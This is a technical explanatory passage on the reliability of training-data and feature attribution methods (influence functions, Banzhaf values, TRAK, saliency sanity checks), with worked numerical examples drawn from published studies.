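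Basu and colleagues also tried ImageNet, a dataset of 1.2 million images, and found correlations below 0.15 for both of the test images they chose. To measure the effect of removing a training image, they continued training the finished model for two epochs without it. As a check, they also continued for two epochs with all the images, and the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Further training alone could therefore change the loss much more than removing an image does, so the low correlations are weak evidence against the influence function.

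### Was the test at fault?

Epifano and colleagues argue that flawed validation may have caused the apparent fragility. They repeated the iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the rank correlation. They say their result differs from the earlier one because the earlier study didn't repeat the experiment or use statistical tests.

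Their experiment was not an exact replication, however, because they computed influence from the last layer's gradients and retrained only that layer. Extra hidden layers are less likely to make an estimate inaccurate if their weights stay fixed during retraining. A non-significant result also does not show that depth and width have no effect. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, they too saw accuracy fall sharply as models grew.

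Epifano and colleagues object to the use of rank correlation. They show two networks that both reach a rank correlation of about 0.85, although the estimated changes in loss closely follow the true changes, apart from their scale, in one network and deviate considerably in the other. They also object to retraining from the finished weights. On handwritten digits, the test loss jumped sharply during this retraining, which they take as a sign that the model had left the minimum around which the influence function makes its approximation. Basu and colleagues had compared this shortcut with retraining from scratch and found similar correlations, but Epifano and colleagues doubt that the shortcut works for large models and datasets.

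They also point out that the effect of removing one example shrinks as the dataset grows. Removing an example changes its weight in the average loss by about 0.0067 for the iris data but by about 0.000017 for the full set of handwritten digits.

Epifano and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine where or why the validation fails, but they conclude that, because it is flawed, there is no evidence that influence functions give inaccurate explanations. By the same reasoning, the validation can't show that the explanations are accurate.

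Later work answered part of this. Nguyen and colleagues showed in 2023 that the true leave-one-out effect is unstable and that gradient dot products are about as noisy as influence functions, so the influence-function formula can't be the only cause of the noise. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* replies to Basu and colleagues that we should expect a low correlation with leave-one-out retraining when training is noisy, even if the method predicts the distribution of outputs well. The linear datamodeling score avoids much of the problem by removing half the dataset at a time and averaging over several models. Basu and colleagues had themselves suggested measuring groups of examples in large models.

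These explanations don't show that every influence function estimate is reliable. The two LeNet results came from the same model and validation procedure, yet changing the test image cut the correlation by about two-thirds.

### A valuation rule designed for noisy training

Another way to handle the noise in leave-one-out effects is to choose a different quantity that is less sensitive to it. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) does this for data valuation, which scores each example by its contribution to a model's overall performance, measured here as accuracy on held-out data. Across five training runs on CIFAR-10, the average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out values and about 0.038 for the Shapley value, the most widely studied alternative.

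Fewer than 10% of the top-ranked examples stayed at the top in every run, for any cut-off up to the top half. If the five rankings were unrelated, about 6% of the top half would stay there by chance.

Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values all belong to a family called semivalues. Let $U(S)$ be the accuracy of a model trained on a subset $S$ of the training set. Adding example $i$ to $S$ changes the accuracy by $U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)$, and a semivalue is a weighted average of these changes over subsets. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest subset, the one that contains every other example. Shapley gives each subset size the same total weight. The Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed in 1964 and which game theorists have used since, gives every subset the same weight. For $n$ examples it is

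$$\phi(i) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \left[ U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S) \right].$$

This value equals the average accuracy over all subsets that contain $i$ minus the average over all subsets that don't. An analyst can estimate it by training models on random subsets, and every model helps estimate the value of every example. With 1,000 models, each value is the difference between two averages of about 500 runs. If the noise from the seeds has a standard deviation of $s$, it adds an error of only about $0.06s$ to the value, compared with $1.4s$ for a leave-one-out value from one pair of runs. Variation between subsets adds some sampling error too. Datamodels are closely related, since an ordinary linear regression on models trained on such subsets estimates the same quantity.

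Wang and Jia measure robustness by a "safety margin", the smallest disturbance to the performance scores that can reverse the order of two examples. They count only pairs that the undisturbed scores separate clearly at every subset size. The safety margin is a worst-case measure and assumes nothing about how the noise is distributed. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of any semivalue, exponentially larger than those of the Shapley and leave-one-out values.

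The Banzhaf value lacks efficiency, the property that the values of all the examples add up to the performance of the full model. If a model is 90% accurate, its Shapley values sum to 0.90, so each can serve as a share of the accuracy, but its Banzhaf values need not sum to 0.90. Wang and Jia consider this a small loss because tasks such as finding bad data use only the ranking, which stays the same when every value is multiplied by a positive constant. However, the size of the values also matters to someone interpreting a tenfold rise.

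The Banzhaf value also measures something different from leave-one-out, because most of the subsets it averages over contain about half the data. Suppose an example has one exact copy, and accuracy rises by the same amount whether a subset contains one of them or both. The example's leave-one-out value is zero, since the copy can replace it. Its Banzhaf value is half the rise, since half the subsets lack the copy. Deleting the copy increases the leave-one-out value from zero to the full rise, but only doubles the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value is steadier here, but it is less informative about the effect of removing the example from the actual training set.

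### Reproducible but biased scores

A score can also be stable because it misses the variation in the true effect. When the initial weights varied, the gradient cosine had an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits, compared with 0.331 for the leave-one-out effect. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence and warn against methods that are much more stable than the effect they estimate. Anyone choosing an estimator by repeatability alone would have picked the gradient cosine, even though its average scores did not track the true average effects.

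Heavy damping can also make scores more repeatable, because a larger damping constant reduces the effect of errors in the estimated curvature. But it shrinks the contribution of flat directions too, and averaging over more seeds does not restore that contribution.

Errors of scale are just as reproducible. To correct them, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* multiplies a training example's gradient by the exact curvature and then by the approximate inverse. If the approximation were right, this would return the original gradient. The paper finds the single factor that brings the results closest to the original gradients across the training examples, and uses it to rescale the approximate curvature. The correction requires no retraining, so a developer can apply it to both versions of a model before comparing their scores. If every score has risen about tenfold and the rise disappears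 after the correction, the rise came from the curvature approximation.

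## Can scores from two models or checkpoints be compared?

Averaging over seeds and correcting the curvature can make two scores more accurate, but the scores may still measure different things. An influence function estimates the effect of slightly reweighting training examples around one set of model weights, so scores computed at two checkpoints apply to two different models.

The formula for the score combines the query gradient, the inverse curvature and the training gradient, and all three generally differ between checkpoints. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* therefore concludes that we can't attribute a difference between scores from different checkpoints to a change in the training example, and that we shouldn't compare the sizes of those scores directly.

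The argument supports the first conclusion, but the second is stronger than it justifies. If each score, divided by the training set size, accurately estimated how removing the example from training would affect that model, both would be in nats, and their difference would be a real change in reliance on the example, whatever caused it. In practice, the scores are rarely that accurate and their errors depend on the checkpoint, so the rule is sensible for uncorrected scores.

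The researchers instead made a comparison at one fixed checkpoint. They had rewritten the responses of some fine-tuning examples as abstentions, and wanted to know how this changed each example's influence on abstention. They kept the original model's weights, query gradient and curvature, and recomputed only the training gradient:

$$\Delta s = \nabla L_{\text{query}}^{\top} H^{-1} \left[ \nabla L(z_{\text{new}}) - \nabla L(z_{\text{old}}) \right].$$

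A positive change means the new response does more than the old one to reduce the loss on the query. The scores rose for every group of examples, and went from negative to positive for those that had appeared to harm abstention. This comparison isolates the effect of the new response, but only for a model trained on the old one, so it does not estimate how much a retrained model relies on the new response.

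### Swapping one factor at a time

The same rise in score can have different causes. For example, if a model with one parameter has a query gradient of 0.5, a training gradient of 0.02, and curvature plus damping of 1.0, the score is 0.5 × 0.02 / 1.0 = 0.01, ignoring its sign. If the curvature plus damping is 0.1 instead, the score is 0.1, although both gradients are the same.

Suppose the damping is 0.01 in both cases and the curvature fell from 0.99 to 0.09. The loss is now flatter, so the model really does respond more strongly to the training example, and the same push from it moves the refitted parameter 11 times as far.

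If the curvature was 0.09 all along and someone lowered the damping from 0.91 to 0.01, the rise in the score is an artefact of the damping, because refitting would move the parameter exactly as far as before. The later score is still the better estimate. The score without damping would be about 0.11, so the heavy damping had made the earlier score much too low.

An analyst can find the cause of a rise by starting with the first model's factors and replacing them one at a time with the second model's. In both cases above, replacing either gradient leaves the score at 0.01, and replacing the curvature plus damping raises it to 0.1. Replacing the curvature and the damping separately then shows which of the two changed.

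If two factors change, their shares of the rise can depend on which one the analyst swaps first. Suppose the query gradient doubles to 1.0 and the curvature plus damping falls to 0.2, so the score again rises from 0.01 to 0.10. If the analyst swaps the query gradient first, it adds 0.01 and the curvature term adds 0.08. In the other order, the curvature term adds 0.04 and the query gradient adds 0.05. Ratios avoid this problem when there is only one parameter, because the two changes multiply the score by 2 and by 5 in either order.

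With more than one parameter, even the ratios depend on the order in which the factors are swapped. Suppose a model has two parameters and the training gradient is (0.1, 0.1). The query gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the curvature along the second parameter falls from 1 to 0.1, while the curvature along the first stays at 1. The score rises from 0.1 to 1.0. Swapping only the query gradient or only the curvature leaves the score at 0.1, so whichever is swapped second appears to cause the whole tenfold rise. The rise requires both changes, because the query became sensitive to the same direction in which the loss became flatter. Averaging each factor's contribution over all orders gives a single answer (the Shapley value, applied to factors instead of training examples), but it can hide such an interaction.

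Swapping also requires that the weights of the two models correspond. This is a reasonable assumption for nearby checkpoints of one run, or for two models fine-tuned lightly from the same base. But two networks trained from different initial weights may compute similar functions with their hidden units in a different order, so the dot product of their gradients would be meaningless.

### What influence functions approximate

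Even at a single checkpoint, an influence function may not estimate the effect of retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the discrepancy between the two into five parts. They call three of them gaps, because they are differences between questions and not mistakes in a calculation:

- **The warm-start gap.** Retraining from scratch can reach a different solution from retraining that starts at the current weights. The influence function describes the second.
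- **The proximity gap.** Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the current weights, which ordinary retraining doesn't have.
- **The non-convergence gap.** If training stopped early, retraining from the current weights changes them largely because training continues, whether or not the example is present.

The other two parts are errors. One comes from treating the model's response as linear, and the other from inverting the curvature only approximately.

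Bae and colleagues then define the quantity that influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If the current weights are $\theta_s$, the PBRF gives the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} D_i(\theta, \theta_s) \;-\; \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_s \rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new prediction lies above a straight-line extrapolation from the current one. For common losses, this amounts to training on the current model's predictions instead of the true labels. The current weights are then already optimal, so further training alone doesn't change them. The second term reduces the weight on $z$, with $\epsilon = 1/N$ for full removal. The third term penalises changes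 to the model's weights, where $\lambda$ is the damping constant.

To test this account, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, for each of several networks trained on handwritten digits. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the influence function's predicted changes in test loss and three versions of the true change:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from current weights | PBRF |
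|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The match with the PBRF is clear, although LeNet's rank correlation with it was only 0.52. The retraining columns are less informative because there was only one retraining per deletion and, with 20 deletions, a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 is not statistically significant.

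Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF, which is not the quantity people usually assume they estimate. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the PBRF for language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped score as the exact influence for the PBRF. The score is exact for an infinitesimal change in an example's weight. Removing an example entirely is a finite change, so the linear estimate has some error, and Bae and colleagues saw this error grow sharply as they removed more examples.

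Two scores with different damping measure different quantities, even for the same model, because $\lambda$ is part of the PBRF's definition. Using the same damping at two checkpoints doesn't make their scores fully comparable, because the effect of damping depends on the curvature. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the curvature in some direction falls from 1 to 0.001, that direction's contribution grows about 92-fold, whereas without damping it would grow a thousandfold.

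The non-convergence gap also differs between checkpoints. It shrank with longer training in a multilayer perceptron, and it was the largest of the five parts in a small transformer language model trained for ten epochs. Scores from an early checkpoint may therefore differ more from the effect of retraining than scores from a late one.

### When only the final model is available

Someone who downloads a model often has no checkpoints and can't repeat its training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that an analyst with only the final weights can measure how sensitive the model is to an example now, but needs the training algorithm to measure how much that example contributed to the model.

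Their standard for measuring this sensitivity is further training. Starting from the final weights, the analyst trains one copy on the full dataset and another on the dataset without $z$, then compares the outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ f(\text{trained further on } D) - f(\text{trained further on } D \text{ without } z) \right].$$

(Wei and colleagues subtract in the opposite order.) The average is over seeds. A model that has not converged will change with further training even on the same dataset, but this change occurs in both copies, so it largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In Basu and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, this comparison would have separated the effect of removing an image from the effect of training for longer.

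In the same framework, a linear approximation to the training loss makes the sensitivity equal to the dot product of the two gradients divided by $\lambda$. Dividing $\lambda$ by ten then multiplies every score by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged. A quadratic approximation gives influence functions with a term that the usual formula omits. This term depends on how far the weights would move if training on the full dataset continued, so it disappears at convergence but may be substantial at an early checkpoint.

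Wei and colleagues compared eight estimators with actual further training on tabular, image and text data. Gradient dot products and similar methods sometimes matched it well at first, but the match got worse as training continued. Influence functions were more stable but never matched it as well as the simpler methods did at their best. The amount of further training therefore affects what the standard measures. A comparison between two models needs the same number of steps and the same learning rate for both, because otherwise the difference may come from the procedure.

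### Errors that depend on the size of the model and dataset

An estimator's bias can change between two versions of a model even when its settings do not. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) examines one such bias. Removing a training example removes both its gradient and its share of the curvature, but the standard formula ignores the change in curvature. As a result, the formula underestimates the effect of removing an example when there are few examples per parameter. The error is small when there are many.

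For models such as logistic regression, the correction is a single factor:

$$\text{rescaled influence} = \frac{\text{influence}}{1 - h},$$

where $h$, the example's leverage, measures how much of the curvature in the relevant direction comes from that example. Suppose the influence function gives 0.01 for an example in both versions of a model, but its leverage rises from 0.05 to 0.905. The rescaled estimate rises from about 0.0105 to 0.105, so the ordinary score would miss a tenfold increase in the effect.

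Without weight decay or other regularisation, the average leverage equals the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins's film-review model has 512 parameters and 40,000 training examples, so an example with average leverage needs a correction of about 1%. Their spam model has 3,294 parameters and 4,137 training examples, so the correction is a factor of nearly five. Regularisation reduces both figures, but changing the size of the training set will still usually change the bias.

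In tests on image, email and audio classification, between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples were removed and a logistic regression was refitted. The ordinary influence function typically underestimated the changes in loss and predictions, while the rescaled version followed them closely. With strong regularisation, the two versions agreed. Every model was a logistic regression on fixed features, so the results don't show how well rescaling works for a whole neural network.

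TRAK has a different problem of scale. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analyse each of its approximations in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*. The leave-one-out formula adds little error, but replacing the network with a linear model can introduce an error as large as the influence itself. Random projection shrinks large and small scores by different amounts.

If $d$ is the number of parameters and $k$ the number of dimensions after projection, a training example identical to the query has its score reduced by a factor of about $k/d$. An unrelated example's score is reduced by only about $\sqrt{k/d}$. The table shows the result in a simulation with 200 parameters. It compares the low end of the scores for identical examples (the 5th percentile) with the high end for unrelated ones (the 95th), ignoring signs:

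| Quantity | Identical, low end | Unrelated, high end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True influence | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| Linear model only | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| TRAK, 150 dimensions | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| TRAK, 100 dimensions | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| TRAK, 50 dimensions | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| TRAK, 20 dimensions | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

Increasing the number of dimensions, $k$, from 20 to 150 raises the low-end score for identical examples elevenfold, without any change to the model or data. At 50 dimensions or fewer, some identical examples score below some unrelated ones. Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK can separate strongly influential examples from weak ones if $k$ is large enough, but does not preserve the exact ranking or the size of the scores.

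Doubling a model's size while keeping the projection dimension fixed should therefore cut high scores by about half. This prediction is uncertain for large neural networks because the main proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, though experiments on CIFAR-10 gave qualitatively similar results.

### Changing the query set

When the target quantity is an average over several queries, an example's influence score is the average of its scores on the individual queries. Suppose the example about the non-existent treaty raises the log-probability of "I don't know" by 0.02 on questions with a false premise and has no effect on other unanswerable questions. The example's score is 0.002 if a tenth of the queries have a false premise, and ten times as high, 0.02, if they all do.

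In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) measured how much the choice of prompts can change both the ranking and the size of scores. They studied refusals by the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from 75 features of the model's internal activity. The prompts used to fit the regression serve as the query set. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they then estimated how one training step would change the regression's coefficients.

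Two substantially overlapping sets of harmful prompts gave similar rankings of the fine-tuning examples, with a Spearman correlation of 0.862. The correlation between rankings from these sets and rankings from a half-harmful, half-harmless set was only 0.627 to 0.721. The mixed set also gave systematically smaller effects for 72 of the 75 features, with a median shift of 0.56 standard deviations.

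Scores were less stable with smaller prompt sets. With 2,000 harmful prompts, the difference in average score between examples that teach refusal and examples that teach compliance ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, so even its sign depended on which prompts the researchers sampled.

These scores describe the regression, which only roughly approximates the model. On the mixed set, the regression predicted 69.6% of refusal decisions correctly, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. Changing the prompts also means refitting the regression, so some of the shift may come from its new coefficients rather than from how the model responds to training. The exact correlations may not hold for ordinary influence functions, but the averaging argument applies directly to those functions.

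### Using one local estimator at every checkpoint

Bayesian influence functions offer a uniform procedure for scoring examples at different checkpoints. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse curvature with a sample of models whose weights lie close to the checkpoint. They measure how the loss on the training example and the target quantity vary together across the sample. If the target rises when the example's loss falls, the example has a positive influence:

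$$\text{BIF}(z) = -\,\text{Cov}\left[ L(z,\theta),\, f(\theta) \right].$$

The covariance appears because the sampling probability of each set of weights is proportional to

$$\exp\left( -\sum_i L(z_i,\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2 \right),$$

where $\gamma$ controls how closely the sample stays to the checkpoint $\theta_s$. Giving $z$ slightly more weight in the sum makes models with a high loss on $z$ less likely. The resulting rate of change in the average of $f$ is exactly the negative covariance.

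The method is closely related to the damped influence function. In the one-parameter example, if the total training loss is quadratic and the two gradients are constant, the sampled parameter has a variance of $1/(\text{curvature}+\gamma)$. The covariance then has size 0.5 × 0.02 / (curvature + $\gamma$), where $\gamma$ replaces the damping. In a neural network, the sample also captures features of the loss that a single curvature matrix leaves out.

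Kreer and colleagues' method needs no matrix inversion and works for any differentiable architecture, so an analyst can apply it throughout training. But the sampled models change with the checkpoint, so *From Reweighting to Rewriting* does not compare absolute Bayesian scores between checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it scores the original and rewritten responses on the same sampled models and takes the difference. The rewritten response scored higher throughout fine-tuning, and this finding does not depend on a score of 0.1 meaning the same thing at every checkpoint.

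Using the correlation instead of the covariance stops examples with highly variable losses from dominating. But a correlation, like a cosine, can't measure how much an effect changed in nats.

Sampling also introduces errors. Kreer and colleagues warn that their sampler may be biased for neural networks, and that nobody has a rigorous way to choose $\gamma$ or the sampling temperature, although both are part of the score's definition. At a checkpoint that has not converged, the sampled weights also tend to drift towards a lower loss, and only $\gamma$ limits this drift. The PBRF avoids it by treating the current predictions as correct.

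Kreer and colleagues found that their results were stable over a wide range of settings, but they measured stability with the linear datamodeling score, which does not measure whether the attribution scores stay the same size.

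## What does research on attribution robustness show?

Feature attribution scores the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, rather than the training examples. A pixel's score estimates how much it contributed to the model's output on that image, and the scores together form a heatmap, or attribution map. Since 2017, researchers have studied how these maps can change while the model's prediction stays the same. This is relevant because a training example's score may also change without a change in the model's behaviour.

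The simplest attribution method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Integrated gradients averages this gradient over a series of images between a reference image, such as a black one, and the real image, then multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's difference from the reference. Occlusion replaces part of the input with a neutral value and measures how much the output falls.

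Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) say in *Robust Explainability* that a good method's attributions shouldn't change much when a small change to the input doesn't change the model's decision, but should change a lot when a small malicious change reverses it.

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, express the first requirement as a formula. For an input $x$ with attribution map $S(x)$, attribution robustness is

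$$r(x) = 1 - \max_{\tilde{x}}\, d\left[S(\tilde{x}),\, S(x)\right],$$

where $d$ measures how different two maps are, and $\tilde{x}$ ranges over inputs that are very close to $x$ and have the same predicted class. The formula fixes the class but not the output behind it. If a class's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the prediction is the same, but a different map may correctly reflect the model's lower confidence.

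Most of these studies change the input to a fixed model, so their findings apply only by analogy to comparing a training example's scores between two versions of a model on the same input.

### Overlap and rank correlation

Researchers usually compare two sets of attributions by top-$k$ overlap or rank correlation. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that stay in the top $k$. Rank correlation compares the whole ordering. Spearman's version correlates the ranks, and Kendall's is the share of feature pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped.

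Both measures can exaggerate a change when scores are nearly tied:

| Feature | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 | 1 |
| B | 0.102 | 2 | 0.099 | 5 |
| C | 0.101 | 3 | 0.100 | 4 |
| D | 0.100 | 4 | 0.101 | 3 |
| E | 0.099 | 5 | 0.102 | 2 |

No score has changed by more than 0.003, A is still far ahead, and the Pearson correlation between the scores is above 0.999. Yet the Spearman rank correlation is 0, the Kendall rank correlation is −0.2 and the top-2 overlap is half.

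Like the linear datamodeling score, both measures stay the same if every score rises tenfold. A rise in a single score affects them only if it changes the order. If thousands of training examples have scores near zero, a rise from 0.0002 to 0.0020 could move one of them up thousands of places, while a rise from 0.5 to 5 would not move an example that already ranked first.

### Different maps for the same prediction

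Ghorbani, Abid and Zou started this line of research with *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). They searched for changes to an image that were too small to see and left the predicted label unchanged, but altered the attribution map as much as possible. They tested gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. Their main test used 512 randomly chosen ImageNet images that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly, and they also trained their own network on CIFAR-10.

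All three methods could give very different maps for images that looked identical and had the same label. In the published examples, no colour value changed by more than 8 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255, but the highlighted area moved to parts of the image that a person would not consider relevant.

Ghorbani and colleagues trace the fragility to the shape of the function the network computes. This function is roughly made of many flat pieces, and its gradient can change abruptly where two pieces meet. The function $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ is a simple example. At the point (1.001, 1.000), the output is 1.001 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the first feature gets all the credit. At (1.000, 1.001), the output is still 1.001, but the second feature gets all the credit.

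Both gradients are correct for very small changes but don't approximate larger ones well. For example, if $x_1$ falls from 1.001 to 0.5 at the first point, the output falls by only 0.001, because $x_2$ then determines it.

These experiments were designed to find the worst case, so they show that a map can change this much, but not how often it happens by accident. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) studied a more ordinary factor, the settings of the attribution methods. They tested seven methods on 1,735 ImageNet images that all four of their classifiers labelled correctly.

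Changing one common setting often produced a different attribution map, much as seeds and settings affect influence functions. LIME, which hides random parts of an image and fits a simple model to the results, gave a different map when only its random seed changed. Occlusion, which covers part of the image with a patch, highlighted a larger area when the patch was larger.

Bansal and colleagues also measured the maps' accuracy, for example by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and checking how quickly the class probability fell. Some settings caused up to ten times more variation in accuracy than others. Averaging accuracy over the whole dataset hid this variation, since gains on some images can offset losses on others.

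Stability also depended on the model. Two of the classifiers had been trained to make their predictions resistant to small pixel changes. When Bansal and colleagues added random noise to the images, the rank correlation between the original and new gradient maps was about 36 times higher for these classifiers than for the ordinary ones. However, the resistant classifiers were less accurate (56% for the resistant version of ResNet-50, compared with 76% for the ordinary version).

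### Testing which scores stand out from noise

If attributions vary, an analyst can sample them repeatedly and test which ones are consistently high. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for this called MeTFA. It adds random noise to the input several times, computes the attributions each time, and tests whether each feature's median score is above a threshold the user chooses.

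The test counts how many of a feature's sampled scores are above the threshold. If the feature's median score is exactly at the threshold, each sampled score has an even chance of being above it, whatever the distribution of the scores. This count then follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. With ten samples, the probability that nine or more are above the threshold is 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. For eight or more, it is about 5.5%.

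At a 5% significance level, MeTFA would therefore mark the feature as significantly important if at least nine of the ten scores were above the threshold, and as significantly unimportant if at most one was. If two to eight scores were above it, the result would be inconclusive.

Counting also gives a confidence interval for the median. With ten samples, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest score contains the median about 98% of the time. An interval based on the mean would need many more samples to be reliable, and one extreme score could distort it. Gan and colleagues average the scores inside the interval to produce a smoother map.

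Testing many features at once produces false positives. If 10,000 pixels all had medians exactly at the threshold, about 107 would appear significantly important with ten samples each.

An analyst could apply the same test to a training example's scores from ten training runs with different seeds. The test would show whether the score consistently exceeds the threshold but, like any test based on repeated runs, it would not detect systematic error.

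### Stable because it ignores the model

Reducing noise can also hide real differences between models. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. As Bansal and colleagues increased the number of copies, the average similarity between the ordinary ResNet-50's SmoothGrad maps and the resistant version's gradient maps rose by a factor of up to about 1.4. Someone comparing the smoothed maps could therefore underestimate how much the two models differ.

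In the extreme case, an attribution method hardly depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the saliency map changed. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

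Gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers had random weights, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model or training data.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on how similarity was measured. When the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, the maps still resembled the originals after randomisation. When they included the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Much of the map's visible structure comes from the image, because integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by each pixel's difference from a reference image. If the reference is black, a black background pixel scores zero whatever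 the model's weights are.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the data. Its experiments used images containing more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, with different models trained to recognise each. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for the trained models differed visibly from its maps for a random model. When an image contains only one object, the maps for a trained and a random network may be similar simply because there is little else to highlight. Failing the original test is therefore a reason to suspect that a method ignores the model, but doesn't prove it.

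Training-data methods can have the same problem. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the gradient cosine was far steadier than the leave-one-out effect it was meant to estimate. One way to check such a method is to recompute the scores with random weights. If the ranking of training examples barely changes, the scores probably reflect the examples' similarity to the query more than anything the model has learned.

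### When a sudden change is correct

Some attributions have to change suddenly to be useful. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove this in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* for attributions that give people recourse, a practical way to change a decision about them.

They call an attribution method recourse sensitive if its scores always point in a direction that leads to the outcome a person wants, through a change no larger than that person can make. The size of the scores doesn't matter, and if the outcome is out of reach, the scores can be anything. They call a method robust if its scores are a continuous function of the input, meaning that the scores never jump.

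"Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust" proves that, for some continuous models, no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive (showing a person which input changes would achieve their goal) and robust (changing only slightly when the input changes slightly). Such a model exists for every goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the person changes their input, as long as the person can start without having met the goal.

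One of their examples, a website that checks profile pictures for contrast, shows how the proof works. Let $d$ be the average brightness of the person minus that of the background. Suppose the user can change $d$ by at most 1, and the website accepts a picture if $d^2$ is at least 1.

- At $d = -0.1$, the user can reach −1 but not 1, so the attribution must be negative (make the person darker).
- At $d = 0.1$, the user can reach 1 but not −1, so it must be positive (make the person lighter).
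- At $d = 0$, the user can go either way, so it can have either sign but can't be zero.

A continuous function can't go from negative to positive without passing through zero. But an attribution of zero gives the user no direction, and every picture in this range can be fixed, so the attribution has to jump. The model's output is 0.01 at both −0.1 and 0.1, and the website rejects both pictures, but the correct advice for one is the opposite of the correct advice for the other.

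The gradient, $2d$, has no jump because it is zero at $d = 0$, but at that point it doesn't show the user what to change. Ratios between gradients near that point are also misleading. Between $d = 0.001$ and $d = 0.01$, the gradient rises tenfold, from 0.002 to 0.02, although the user needs to make almost the same change in both cases.

The theorem does not apply to every model. For example, one attribution can satisfy both requirements if the output is a linear function of the input. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest returning a set of attributions, from which the user in this case would learn that either darker or lighter would work.

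The theorem is about features, but a training example's true effect can also jump while the model's behaviour stays the same. For instance, deleting one of two identical examples can leave behaviour unchanged while the other example's leave-one-out effect jumps from zero. A large rise in the remaining example's attribution score would then be correct.

### Comparing attributions between model versions

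Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, study the change between two versions of a model directly. They compute feature attributions for version A and version B on the same input, subtract one from the other, and compare the result with the change in output. They use occlusion and, for both versions, score the class that B predicts. Their main measures are:

- The total shift, which adds up the absolute changes in all the features' scores and averages this over inputs.
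- Rank overlap, which is the number of features in both versions' top tens divided by the number in either.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how differently the two versions distribute their attribution across features. It ignores overall size.
- Behaviour–attribution coupling (BAC), which is the correlation, across inputs, between the total shift and the size of the change in output.
- Delta conservation error (DCE), which is the average gap between the sum of the attribution changes and the change in output.

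They tested 45 comparisons, made up of three changes to each of five types of classifier on three datasets. Shifts of similar size could have very different relationships with the output:

| Change | Dataset | Total shift | BAC | DCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, unlimited depth to depth 5 | Breast Cancer | 78.55 | 0.94 | 62.33 |
| Nearest neighbours, 5 to 10 neighbours | Digits | 65.81 | 0.28 | 60.91 |
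| Random forest, unlimited depth to depth 5 | Wine | 10.93 | 0.98 | 8.00 |
| Gradient boosting, depth 3 to depth 5 | Wine | 9.50 | 0.04 | 6.50 |

For both random forests, the attributions shifted most on the inputs where the output changed most. For gradient boosting on the Wine data, the two were almost unrelated. The size of an attribution shift is therefore weak evidence by itself of where the output changed.

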